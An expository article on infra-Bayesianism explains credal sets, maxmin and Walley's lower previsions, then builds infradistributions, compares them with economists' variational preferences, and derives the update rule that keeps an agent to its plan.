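# Infra-Bayesianism and how it extends convex sets of probabilities

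## Background: sets of probabilities, worst-case choice and the problem of a missing hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief, choice and learning for an agent with no hypothesis that fully describes its world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) introduced it in August 2020 with a forum post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, and several long mathematical sequels. An ordinary Bayesian agent treats each hypothesis as a single probability distribution, assigns a prior over the hypotheses and updates on what it observes. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is roughly a set of distributions, and the agent judges a plan by how well it does under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan. Statisticians and economists had developed theories of such sets and of worst-case choice decades earlier, and Kosoy and Appel wanted to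 build an account of learning from them.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learning problem is realizable when the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a nonzero prior probability. In that case, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on the merging of opinions guarantees that a Bayesian agent's forecasts come to match the true probabilities of what happens under its policy, the rule that fixes what it does after every possible history. There is no such general guarantee when the problem is not realizable.

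Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) uses a coin to show the range of what can happen when the true hypothesis is missing. The agent believes that the tosses are independent with some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely, so after h heads in n tosses it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles at 1/2, which is about as good as a fixed bias can do. If the coin shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the probability never settles. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, but that side doesn't appear at all in the next run, which is twice as long.

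Kosoy and Appel hold that an agent in the real world is always in this position. The world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents more complex than it is, while an algorithm that must compute with all its hypotheses needs more computation than any one of them. A perfect prediction of the agent's own behaviour would also create a paradox, because the agent could read the prediction and do the opposite.

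One commenter on Gelb's post doubted that complexity is the real obstacle. Suppose a learner must tell apart two functions on graphs, one giving the size of the largest clique (a group of vertices all joined to one another) and the other the size of the largest group with no two vertices joined. Both are infeasible to compute in general, yet the learner can tell them apart with one query, a graph with every possible edge. Another commenter granted this but thought such cases contrived, because it is very hard to believe that people could write down a class of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn and that also contained an exact description of the universe. That seems right for the physical world, though it is a judgement of plausibility rather than a theorem.

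A missing hypothesis can do more damage than a poor forecast. Suppose all of an agent's hypotheses are bandits, environments in which the chance of each observation depends only on the current action. Action X always earns utility 1 and action Y always earns 0, whatever the agent observes. The agent plays Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and after the first break in the pattern it plays X for ever. If every observation is a fair coin toss, the pattern survives t rounds with probability $2^{-t}$, so the agent plays Y twice on average, and under any other bandit the average is at most about 2.2. Over a long life its regret, meaning the gap between the best attainable utility and the utility it gets, is therefore negligible under every hypothesis it has. By the usual standard of learning theory, it has learned the whole class. But if the observations come from a simple device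 that emits 010101…, which is not a bandit, the agent plays Y for ever.

Hypotheses with some internal memory would describe that sequence, but not others that are just as orderly, such as the sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else.

Requiring more than low regret partly protects against this flaw. An agent that maximizes expected utility under its prior, believes that its actions never influence its observations, and gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability will never play Y, because replacing Y with X can only raise its expected utility. It loses this protection once it considers hypotheses in which actions do influence observations. Suppose that seeing a 1 reduces the agent's utility ten times as much as playing Y does, and that the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if the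 agent plays Y until round 1,000, a thousand rounds of 0 will follow. An agent whose prior favours truthful messages will comply. When the promise fails, a new message offers ten times as much for a longer wait, and the agent can keep falling for such promises for a sizeable part of its life. Such a prior is contrived, but the standard guarantees don't rule it out.

### Credal sets and the maxmin rule

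A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents an agent's state of belief. It is convex because it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and closed because it contains its limit points. When there are only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for either one. The agent assigns no probabilities to which member of the set is correct. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

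The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays 1 if the agent draws that colour and 0 otherwise. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because black and red would each need a probability below 50% in urn B, and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

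Suppose the agent knows that between 40 and 60 of the balls in urn B are black. Its credal set is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the maxmin rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected utility. A bet on either colour from B is worth 0.4 in the worst case, and a bet on either colour from A is worth 0.5, so the rule reproduces the common preference for urn A. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in urn B, its chance of winning is exactly 0.5 whatever the urn contains. Mixing two bets worth 0.4 gives one worth 0.5 because anything that lowers the chance of winning on one colour raises it equally on the other.

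Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) showed which preferences amount to maxmin over some credal set. Their theorem had circulated since 1986 in a working paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. The preferences are between acts, each of which assigns a lottery over outcomes to every state of the world. Besides two distinctive conditions, the theorem has some routine ones: the agent can rank any two acts, its ranking is transitive and continuous, and it prefers an act that is better in every state.

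- Certainty independence: if the agent prefers f to g, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an option that is equally good in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

The classical independence axiom requires the ranking of two bets to stay the same when both are mixed with any third bet, which is too strong for urn B. The agent is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from B. But when each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on red from B, the first mixture is worth 0.5 and the second is still worth 0.4. Mixing with a certain payoff preserves the ranking, because a certain payoff cannot hedge either bet.

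Preferences meet all these conditions exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of probabilities such that the agent ranks each act f by

$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)].$$

Unless the agent is indifferent among all options, its preferences determine C uniquely. Gilboa and Schmeidler also read the result as a foundation for the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which Wald had recommended when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. The theorem does not specify where the set comes from or how it should change with evidence.

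### Walley's buying prices

In 1991 Peter Walley arrived at the same sets from the prices at which a person would trade. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* (2008) explains the theory. A gamble is an uncertain reward. Its lower prevision is the highest price at which the person would buy it (strictly, the least upper bound of the acceptable prices), and its upper prevision is the lowest price at which they would sell it. For a bet on black from urn B, the lower prevision is 0.4 and the upper prevision is 0.6. Bruno de Finetti, who founded the betting approach to probability, had in effect required the two to be equal, so that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be willing to sell at it. C.A.B. Smith questioned this requirement in 1961, and Walley built on Smith's criticism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

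Walley asks that a person's prices be coherent: no combination of purchases they already accept should commit them to a higher price for something than the one they named. It follows that the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices, and it can be more. Black from B and red from B fetch 0.4 each, yet the pair pays 1 for certain and is worth 1. This is the same hedging as before, now in the form of a price. Miranda gives the correspondence exactly. Every coherent lower prevision is the minimum expected value over a closed convex set of probabilities, every such set yields one, and the match is one to one. (The probabilities need only be finitely additive, a technical weakening that Gilboa and Schmeidler also adopt.)

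A credal set, a schedule of cautious buying prices and a maxmin valuation carry the same information. Walley's approach differs from maxmin in how it uses that information to choose. Someone offered a choice between a bet on black from urn B and a sure 0.45 would neither buy nor sell the bet at that price, and Walley does not consider it irrational to have no preference. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) identifies Walley as the leading advocate of maximality, a rule on which one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. By that rule the bet and the sure 0.45 are incomparable, whereas a maxmin agent takes the 0.45. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares these and several other rules, including the optimistic opposite of maxmin, which judges options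 by their best case. Adopting credal sets therefore does not require choosing by the worst case. Kosoy and Appel chose the worst-case rule because they wanted provable lower bounds on how well an agent does.

### A hypothesis about part of the world

In learning, the most important use of credal sets is to describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the rule "every other bit is 0" for an infinite sequence of bits corresponds to the set of all distributions that give the rule probability 1. The remaining bits may follow any distribution, including one that no computer could calculate. The set is convex because any mixture of two distributions in it also gives the rule probability 1.

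Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, had already worked this out for pure prediction. An incomplete model is a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences. One example is the set of all distributions under which every second bit repeats the bit before it. Another, which covers any process seen through a noisy sensor, requires only that each of three possible readings have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. Under mild technical conditions, the main theorem constructs a forecaster for any countable list of such models. If the true distribution belongs to a model on the list, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1. The construction is a kind of betting market in which imaginary gamblers bet on each incomplete model and the forecaster sets prices so that the gamblers as a group cannot profit.

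On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Daniel Filan asked Kosoy roughly why an agent shouldn't put an ordinary prior over the members of the set and carry on as a Bayesian. She answered that any such mixture is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits that were meant to be left unspecified. Because the agent can only work with distributions it can compute, it also becomes certain that the world is computationally simple, a belief Kosoy calls dogmatic.

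That argument shows where the Bayesian guarantee stops applying, not that a Bayesian must fail there, and some idealized Bayesians do learn partial rules. Solomonoff induction predicts with a mixture over all programs that gives shorter ones more weight. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary version can fail on "each even bit repeats the last" if someone picks the odd bits by consulting the predictor's own forecasts. They also showed that a normalized version, whose probabilities add up to 1, learns every computable rule of that deterministic kind. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) replaces the ordinary programs with ones that can query a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs using that same device. The resulting predictor learns any incomplete model that consists of computable upper and lower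 bounds on the chance of the next bit. None of these predictors is computable, and the results cover only forecasting, not choosing actions.

Kosoy and Appel's agent can still hold an ordinary Bayesian prior over hypotheses, as Kosoy explained on AXRP, but each hypothesis is a set. To evaluate a plan, the agent finds the worst case within each set, then averages these worst cases, weighted by the prior.

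### What Murphy does and does not assume

Murphy is Kosoy and Appel's name for an imagined adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst member of the set for that policy. Murphy can only choose from the set, so if the hypothesis is that every other bit is 0, those bits stay 0. Nothing in the world has to be hostile. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value, and usually higher. But the agent does assume that the true distribution is in the set, and it loses this guarantee if that assumption is wrong.

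Choosing by the worst case can still lower the agent's expected payoff. If urn B holds 50 black balls, the agent gave up 0.05 in expectation by taking the sure 0.45.

In other cases the worst case is close to what happens. Gelb describes a bet on one of two yes-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. On a scale where winning is 1 and losing is 0, refusing is worth about 0.48, so a Bayesian who expects to be right half the time accepts. But the question is picked by Omega, a predictor that knows both the true answers and what the Bayesian will say, and it picks one the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so the bet is worth 0.25. To avoid this mistake, the Bayesian would have to suppose that giving an answer changes the facts. An agent whose credal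 set leaves Omega's choice open finds that any way of betting has a worst case below 0.48, and refuses.

Adding a single hypothesis, under which any observations may occur, can rule out the 010101 policy. Murphy, who knows the policy, then supplies 010101… forever, so the policy's worst-case utility is 0, whereas always playing X would guarantee 1. The policy now has very high regret under one of the agent's own hypotheses, so a learner with low regret on all of them cannot follow it. This repair fails if seeing a 1 reduces utility far more than playing Y does, because Murphy then does better by sending only 1s. That sequence never triggers the policy's flaw, so the policy again has low regret.

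### Where the theory came from and where to start

Appel at first meant only to gather Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one short write-up. The details did not work out, and Kosoy then found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases. The project took five months. According to the opening post, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and filled out the proof sketches. The post describes the theory as building on imprecise probability, Walley's field. This is a fair description of how the ideas relate logically, but less fair as history, because Kosoy told AXRP that she had not read much of that literature when she had the idea and had probably just heard the general notion.

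Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend their 2020 sequence as an introduction. According to a notice added to the opening post, the sequence's notation is obsolete and its order is unhelpful to a learner, though some of its results appear nowhere else. Newcomers are instead referred to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses only credal sets until its fifth and last part. Kosoy and Appel needed something more general than credal sets from the start, because an agent that updates a credal set one distribution at a time can end up abandoning its own best plan.

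## Infradistributions: what is added to a credal set

To keep such an agent to its plan, Kosoy and Appel attach two numbers to each distribution in the set. The first, λ, is a scale factor for the weight the distribution still has after the agent's observations. The second, b, is the utility the agent can count on from the cases those observations have ruled out. Multiplying a distribution μ by λ gives a non-negative measure m = λμ, whose total may be above or below 1. Kosoy and Appel call the pair (m, b) an affine measure, or a-measure, because an option's value under it is a linear function plus a constant.

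An option here is a continuous function f that gives each outcome a payoff between 0 and 1. (With finitely many outcomes, every function is continuous.) An a-measure values the option at m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m, or the integral if there are infinitely many outcomes. The agent goes by the lowest value that any pair in its set B gives:

$$E_B(f) = \inf_{(m,b) \in B} \big( m(f) + b \big).$$

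If every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0, this is the maxmin value over a credal set.

### Which sets express the same belief

Two different sets can give every option the same value. Kosoy and Appel wanted any two distinct hypotheses to differ in some way that matters to the agent, so they gave all sets that produce the same values one standard form, obtained by enlarging each set as far as possible without changing any value.

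Adding a set's limit points does not change the worst-case value of f, because m(f) + b varies continuously with the pair (m, b). Adding mixtures of its pairs does not change it either, because the value a mixture gives lies between the values of the pairs in it. So we can assume the set is closed and convex, like a credal set.

The remaining step, upper completion, requires measures with negative parts. An sa-measure (the s is for "signed") is a pair (m, b) in which m may be negative in places, provided b is at least as large as the total negative part. The least favourable option for such a pair yields 1 where m is negative and 0 elsewhere, and b is large enough to keep even that option's value from being negative. The sa-measures are therefore exactly the pairs that give no option a negative value. Upper completion adds every sa-measure to every point of the set. This leaves the infimum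 unchanged, because adding an sa-measure to a pair never lowers the value of any option.

A case with two outcomes, x and y, shows why a-measures would not be enough for this step. Let p and q be an option's payoffs at x and y, each between 0 and 1, and let δx and δy be the distributions that make x or y certain. A set that contains only (δx, 0) gives the option a value of p. Adding (δy, 1) to the set does not change that value, because the new pair gives q + 1, which is never less than p. The two sets therefore express the same belief. But the difference between the two pairs, (δy − δx, 1), has a mass of −1 at x, so it is an sa-measure and not an a-measure. Adding a-measures to (δx, 0) can never remove the mass at x, so a completion that used only a-measures would not make the two sets equal.

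A completed set cannot be enlarged further without changing the belief. Since the set is closed and convex, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives, for any pair outside it, a continuous linear function that is lower at that pair than anywhere in the set. This function is nonnegative on every sa-measure, since otherwise adding larger and larger multiples of that sa-measure to a point of the set would lower the function's value without limit. By the theorem that Kosoy and Appel call Functionals to Functions, every continuous linear function with this property is a multiple of m(f) + b for some option f. The outside pair therefore gives f a lower value than the set does, so adding the pair would change the belief.

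A minimal point is one that does not equal another point of the set plus an sa-measure. In the example, (δx, 0) is minimal and (δy, 1) is not. Every point of a closed set equals a minimal point plus an sa-measure, possibly zero, so the minimal points alone determine all the values. Conversely, two closed convex sets with different minimal points give different values to at least one option, so the minimal points identify the belief.

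Kosoy and Appel require the minimal points to be a-measures, because otherwise a better option could get a lower value. For example, the sa-measure (δy − 0.5δx, 0.5) gives the value q − 0.5p + 0.5 to an option with payoff p at x and q at y. If this were the only minimal point, an option with payoff 0 at both outcomes would have value 0.5, and raising its payoff at x to 1 would reduce its value to 0.

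In a later version of the theory, payoffs can be any bounded real numbers. A pair (m, b) that gives no option a negative value must then have m = 0, so upper completion only raises b, and signed measures are no longer needed. The pair (δy, 1) is also no longer redundant when the set contains (δx, 0), because p, the payoff at x, can now exceed q + 1, where q is the payoff at y.

### Normalization

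A probability distribution gives an expected value of 0 to a payoff that is always 0, and of 1 to a payoff that is always 1. Kosoy and Appel require the same of an infradistribution, so E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1. This means that the set must contain pairs with b arbitrarily close to 0, and that the smallest value of λ + b among the minimal points must be 1.

A set that fails this test usually needs only a shift and a change of scale, which replace each pair by

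$$\frac{1}{E(1) - E(0)} \big( m,\; b - E(0) \big).$$

Under the set built from (0.4δx, 0.3) and (0.4δy, 0.1), an option that always yields 0 is worth 0.1, and one that always yields 1 is worth 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from each b, then dividing both the measure and b in each pair by 0.4, gives (δx, 0.5) and (δy, 0) without changing the ranking of options.

The rescaling fails when E(1) = E(0). This happens only if the set has a single minimal point, of the form (0, b), in which case every option has the same worst-case value. This failure is the counterpart of conditioning on an event of probability zero.

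### Beliefs as functions on options

Kosoy and Appel's main theorem about these objects says that the agent's values contain everything the set does. Write h(f) for the value that an infradistribution gives to f. Then h has four properties:

- It is concave: a mixture of two options is worth at least the same mixture of their values.
- It is monotone: raising payoffs never lowers the value.
- It is normalized: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
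- It is uniformly continuous: a small enough change in all the payoffs changes the value only slightly, by a standard that is the same for every option.

Conversely, every function on options with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, namely

$$H = \Big\{ (m,b) : b \ge \sup_f \big( h(f) - m(f) \big) \Big\}.$$

The formula is a version of the Legendre–Fenchel transform from convex analysis. Each pair (m, b) defines a flat surface, the graph of m(f) + b. The set H contains every pair whose surface never falls below the graph of h, and h is the lower envelope of these surfaces. Converting H to h and back returns H.

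A probability distribution is the special case in which h is linear. Since the other conditions are the same, many constructions of probability theory carry over to infradistributions once written in terms of expected values.

The continuity condition is weaker than an upper limit on λ. With a single possible outcome and payoff p, the function h(p) = √p is an infradistribution, and its minimal points are the pairs with λ ≥ 0.5 and b = 1/(4λ). These points have no upper limit on λ because the square root is infinitely steep at 0. Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution bounded if its minimal points have an upper limit on λ, and most of their 2020 results concern bounded infradistributions.

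### A belief that no credal set can express

The pairs (δx, 0.5) and (δy, 0) from the rescaling example give

$$h(p, q) = \min(p + 0.5,\; q).$$

The minimal points are these two pairs and all their mixtures. Murphy may make y certain without giving the agent anything, but must give the agent 0.5 to make x certain.

An option that has a payoff of 0 at x and 1 at y has value h(0, 1) = 0.5. Halving its payoffs does not change its value, since h(0, 0.5) = 0.5. This is impossible under a credal set, because halving every payoff halves the expected value under each distribution and therefore halves the worst case.

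The agent also violates certainty independence, the Gilboa–Schmeidler condition that mixing two options with the same sure outcome should not change their ranking. It prefers a sure 0.6 to the option just described, which is worth 0.5. If each is mixed half and half with a sure 0, the first mixture is worth 0.3 and the second is still worth 0.5, so the preference reverses. By Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, no credal set can reproduce the agent's preferences, whatever the utility function.

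The difference affects how such an agent bets. Suppose it has 0.5 and may stake any part s of it on y at even odds. It ends up with 0.5 − s at x and 0.5 + s at y, which is worth min(1 − s, 0.5 + s). The best stake is 0.25, which gives a value of 0.75. Staking everything or nothing gives only 0.5. With a credal set and utility linear in money, the worst-case gain is proportional to the stake, so it is always optimal to stake either everything or nothing.

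An infradistribution is crisp if all its minimal points have λ = 1 and b = 0. Crisp infradistributions are credal sets in another notation, and their values are Walley's lower previsions and Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utilities. They satisfy

$$h(af + c) = a\,h(f) + c$$

for any sure amount c and any scale a ≥ 0, so long as the payoffs stay in range. Other infradistributions may keep part of this rule or none of it.

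| All minimal points have | Example | What the values satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 and b = 0 (crisp) | min(p, q) | The whole rule |
| λ = 1 | min(p + 0.5, q) | Adding a sure amount to every payoff adds it to the value |
| b = 0 | min(2p, q) | Halving every payoff halves the value |
| λ + b = 1 | min(0.5p + 0.5, q) | Halving every payoff's distance from 1 halves the value's distance from 1 |

Any infradistribution still gives a consistent ranking of all options and never ranks lower payoffs above higher ones. The ranking is also uncertainty-averse because h is concave. It can violate only one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's two distinctive conditions, certainty independence.

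It is less clear what a belief of this kind means as a claim about the world. An agent with a credal set believes that the true distribution is one of its members. One reader of the 2020 introduction objected that a set of a-measures looks more like something fitted to the agent's behaviour than a description of the facts. Kosoy replied that it guarantees a lower bound on expected utility that varies with the true distribution. In the example, if the true probability of x is t, an option's expected utility is at least h(f) − 0.5t. A credal set provides its full guarantee for the distributions inside it and none for the rest, whereas here the guarantee weakens gradually, as if distributions belonged to the set to different degrees. This explains what b means, but not how the agent should arrive at it.

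### What economists already had

Economists had been adding a number to each distribution for some time. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterized the agents that rank options by

$$V(f) = \min_{P} \big\{ E_P[u(f)] + c(P) \big\},$$

where P ranges over all probability distributions and c(P) is a non-negative number that depends on P. The function c is convex, and its lowest value is 0. The same criterion appears in an earlier working paper by the three economists, *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity* (2004). Setting c to 0 on a credal set and to infinity outside it gives back the maxmin rule. The family also includes the multiplier preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, which are widespread in macroeconomics and finance. There c(P) grows with the distance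 of P from a reference model, as measured by relative entropy.

In terms of a-measures, b is c(P) and λ is always 1. The two-point example is such a preference, with c(P) equal to half the probability that P assigns to x. So economic theory already included the case where infradistributions go beyond credal sets.

*The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) compares the axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition implies that when two options are each mixed with the same sure payoff, their ranking stays the same if either the payoff or its share of the mixture changes. Variational preferences require this only for changes in the payoff. The example fits this weaker condition. The agent prefers the uncertain option by 0.5 to 0.3 when both options are mixed half-and-half with a sure 0, and by 1 to 0.8 when they are mixed half-and-half with a sure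 1. Its preference reverses only when the proportions change.

The mathematics is also similar. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that c is unique if utility is unbounded, but that several functions c can represent the same preferences if utility is bounded. These include a smallest and a largest, and any convex function between them that meets a mild continuity condition also works. Upper completion removes the same redundancy. For the belief that x is certain, the largest c is infinite at δy and the smallest is 1 there, which is why including (δy, 1) made no difference above. Their formula for the smallest c is the formula for the lowest b in Kosoy and Appel's duality theorem, restricted to measures with a total of 1.

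Kosoy and Appel wrote in 2020 that they had not found their two main innovations in earlier work. The first was adding data to the distributions so that the agent keeps to its plan after updating, and the second was connecting the result to environments and reinforcement learning. The added number itself was not new, since variational preferences had included it at least sixteen years earlier. The claim to novelty is more plausible for the number's purpose. Maccheroni and colleagues treat c as a measure of the agent's attitude to ambiguity, just as u measures its attitude to risk, whereas in infra-Bayesianism b comes from the agent's plans for the cases that did not occur.

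The variable scale factor goes beyond variational preferences. With h(p, q) = min(2p, q), an option that pays 0 at x and 0.5 at y is worth 0, and adding a sure 0.25 to both payoffs raises its value to 0.5. An agent with variational preferences would gain only 0.25. But economics has related models here too. One divides each expected utility by the agent's degree of confidence in the distribution, which amounts to taking λ ≥ 1 and b = 0. *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion* (Xue 2012) axiomatizes agents that become more willing to bear uncertainty as they grow richer, and shows that variational preferences are the case in which wealth makes no difference. The function min(2p, q) shows this effect of wealth, while min(0.5p + 0.5, q) shows the opposite effect. Infradistributions allow both, so they are not equivalent to Xue's class.

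### Priors over infradistributions

As with credal sets, an agent that holds an ordinary prior over infradistributions averages the values they give:

$$h(f) = \sum_i \zeta_i\, h_i(f),$$

where ζ_i is the probability of hypothesis i. On the side of sets, Murphy picks one pair from each hypothesis, and the prior fixes the proportions in which they are mixed. The result is again an infradistribution, even with infinitely many hypotheses. If the hypotheses are all bounded, the mixture is sure to be bounded too when the average of their largest λs, weighted by the prior, is finite.

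For example, let one hypothesis allow any probability of y and another make y certain, with a prior of one half each. Their values are min(p, q) and q, and the average is min(0.5p + 0.5q, q), which is the worst case over all distributions that give y a probability of at least 0.5. A prior over credal sets thus yields another credal set. Complete uncertainty about which hypothesis holds would give the lower of the two values, which here is min(p, q).

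Averaging also limits how much possible disasters affect a worst-case agent's choices. Suppose the agent gives 5% weight to a hypothesis under which anything may happen, including its own destruction whatever it does. Every option then has a worst case of 0 under that hypothesis, so the agent's choice depends only on the hypotheses that make up the other 95%. If some options would be worth slightly more than others in the disaster, the hypothesis does affect the choice, but only in proportion to that difference and to its 5% weight.

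## How beliefs are updated, and whether the agent keeps to its plan

The usual way to update a credal set is to condition every distribution in it on the observation by Bayes' rule and keep all the results. This is Walley's generalized Bayes rule, which economists call full Bayesian updating. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived it from a condition on preferences. If an agent would value an option f at y after observing an event E, then before the observation it should also value at y a bet that pays f if E occurs and y if it doesn't. When every distribution in the set gives E a positive probability, a maxmin agent meets this condition if and only if it conditions the whole set. Pires considers the rule suitably conservative, because the agent drops a distribution only when it is sure that the distribution is wrong.

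But the condition covers only bets that pay y when E does not occur. Most plans have a different payoff in those cases, and an agent that follows the rule can then come to prefer abandoning its own plan.

### A coin and two environments

Kosoy and Appel use a fair coin to demonstrate the problem. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a payoff that depends on which of two environments it is in. It has Knightian uncertainty about which environment that is.

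| Environment | Lands heads, says "heads" | Lands heads, says "tails" | Lands tails, says "heads" | Lands tails, says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, so a good plan includes it. If the agent also says "tails" on heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. If it says "heads" on heads, it expects 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. The maxmin plan is therefore to say "tails" whatever the coin shows.

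Now the coin lands heads. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so conditioning leaves both in the set. Either answer then yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer prefers "tails".

An indifferent agent might still follow its plan, but a small change to the payoffs makes it prefer to deviate. One reader of the 2020 introduction asked what happens in REVERSE HEADS if saying "heads" on heads has a payoff of 0.1 instead of 0. Matching the coin is then worth 0.3 beforehand, still less than the 0.5 from always saying "tails". After seeing heads, however, the conditioned agent says "heads", because that guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees nothing. Judged from the start, this agent would be better off not looking at the coin, since saying "tails" blindly guarantees 0.5 and looking leads it to a policy worth 0.3.

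### Keeping account of what did not happen

Conditioning on heads discards the payoffs on tails, where the plan gets 1 in COPY but only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Because of that difference, the same bad result on heads would leave the agent with a lower expected payoff, calculated before the toss, in REVERSE HEADS than in COPY.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps this information in the number b of each a-measure. Let p be the payoff of the agent's answer in COPY and q its payoff in REVERSE HEADS, now that the coin has landed heads. Each environment keeps a mass of 0.5, the probability it gave to heads. The plan to say "tails" on tails contributes b = 0.5 in COPY and b = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Before normalization, an answer is therefore worth min(0.5p + 0.5, 0.5q + 0.25). Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 gives

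$$\min(p + 0.5,\; q),$$

which is the function from the previous section that no credal set can express. It values "tails" at 0.5 and "heads" at 0, in agreement with the plan.

Suppose the agent had instead planned to say "heads" on tails. That answer would have earned 0 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the values of b are 0 and 0.25, and the updated function is min(p, q + 0.5). Now "heads" is worth 0.5 and "tails" is worth 0, so what the agent should say after heads depends on what it would have said after tails. "Heads" is also the better choice when judged from the start, because given the mistake on tails, saying "heads" on heads guarantees 0.25 overall and saying "tails" guarantees nothing.

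The mass also matters when the distributions disagree about how likely the observation was. Suppose distribution A gave it a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. Conditioning discards this fiftyfold difference. Let p and q now be an option's expected payoffs under A and B after the observation. If the agent would have received 0 without the observation, the updated value is min(50p, q), which depends almost entirely on B, even though the observation is evidence against B. If the agent would have received 1, the updated value is min(p, 0.02q + 0.98), which depends almost entirely on A.

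The dependence on B follows from caring about the worst case before the observation, even though it looks perverse. The worst case is the distribution that makes the observation unlikely if it is the agent's only chance of a payoff, and likely if it is the only way to lose something.

### The general formula

For an infradistribution with values h, Kosoy and Appel define the update as

$$(h|L,g)(f) = \frac{h\big(Lf + (1-L)g\big) - h\big((1-L)g\big)}{h\big(L + (1-L)g\big) - h\big((1-L)g\big)}.$$

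Here L(x) is the probability that outcome x produces the observation. When the agent observes a finite history, L is 1 on the histories that begin with it and 0 on all others. The function g gives the payoffs the agent would have received without the observation. So Lf + (1 − L)g is a complete plan, with f in the cases the observation allows and g in the rest. The formula takes the value of this plan, subtracts its value when f is 0, and divides by the difference between its values when f is 1 and when f is 0.

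If h is the expected value under a single distribution μ, then g cancels and the formula becomes μ(Lf)/μ(L), which is Bayes' rule. For a set of distributions, g generally doesn't cancel, because the payoffs in g help determine which distribution in the set is the worst case.

The denominator takes the place of the observation's probability, but it measures how much the agent still stands to gain or lose. For a credal set, it equals the lowest probability of the observation if g is 0 everywhere and the highest if g is 1 everywhere, which for A and B are 0.01 and 0.5. If the denominator is zero, the set can't be normalized, so the update is undefined. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of zero doesn't cause this by itself. It stays in the set as a pair (0, b), which caps the value of every option.

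Updating a crisp infradistribution usually gives one that isn't crisp. The distributions in a credal set generally differ in the probability they assign to the observation, in the expected utility from outcomes the observation rules out, or in both, so the updated pairs have different values of λ or b. Normalization can't remove these differences because it applies the same shift and scale to every pair.

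The InfraBayes theorem extends the update to an agent with an ordinary prior over infradistributions. With ζ_i as before, let P_i be the denominator above, calculated for hypothesis i. Then

$$\Big(\sum_i \zeta_i h_i\Big)\Big|L,g \;=\; \frac{\sum_i \zeta_i P_i\,(h_i|L,g)}{\sum_i \zeta_i P_i},$$

where a hypothesis with P_i = 0 simply drops out, provided that not all of them do. The agent can update each hypothesis separately and then reweight, just as a Bayesian does, except that the weights are stakes. Suppose it gives equal prior weight to the credal set spanned by A and B and to a single distribution under which the observation had a probability of 0.25. If g is 1, the credal set's weight rises to 2/3. If g is 0, it falls to 1/26. The same evidence can count for a hypothesis or against it, depending on what the agent stood to gain elsewhere.

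### Belief functions

So far each option has been a fixed list of payoffs. An agent that acts over time also influences which histories occur. An environment specifies the probability of each observation given the history and the latest action, so it yields one distribution over histories for each policy. A set of environments yields a set of distributions for each policy.

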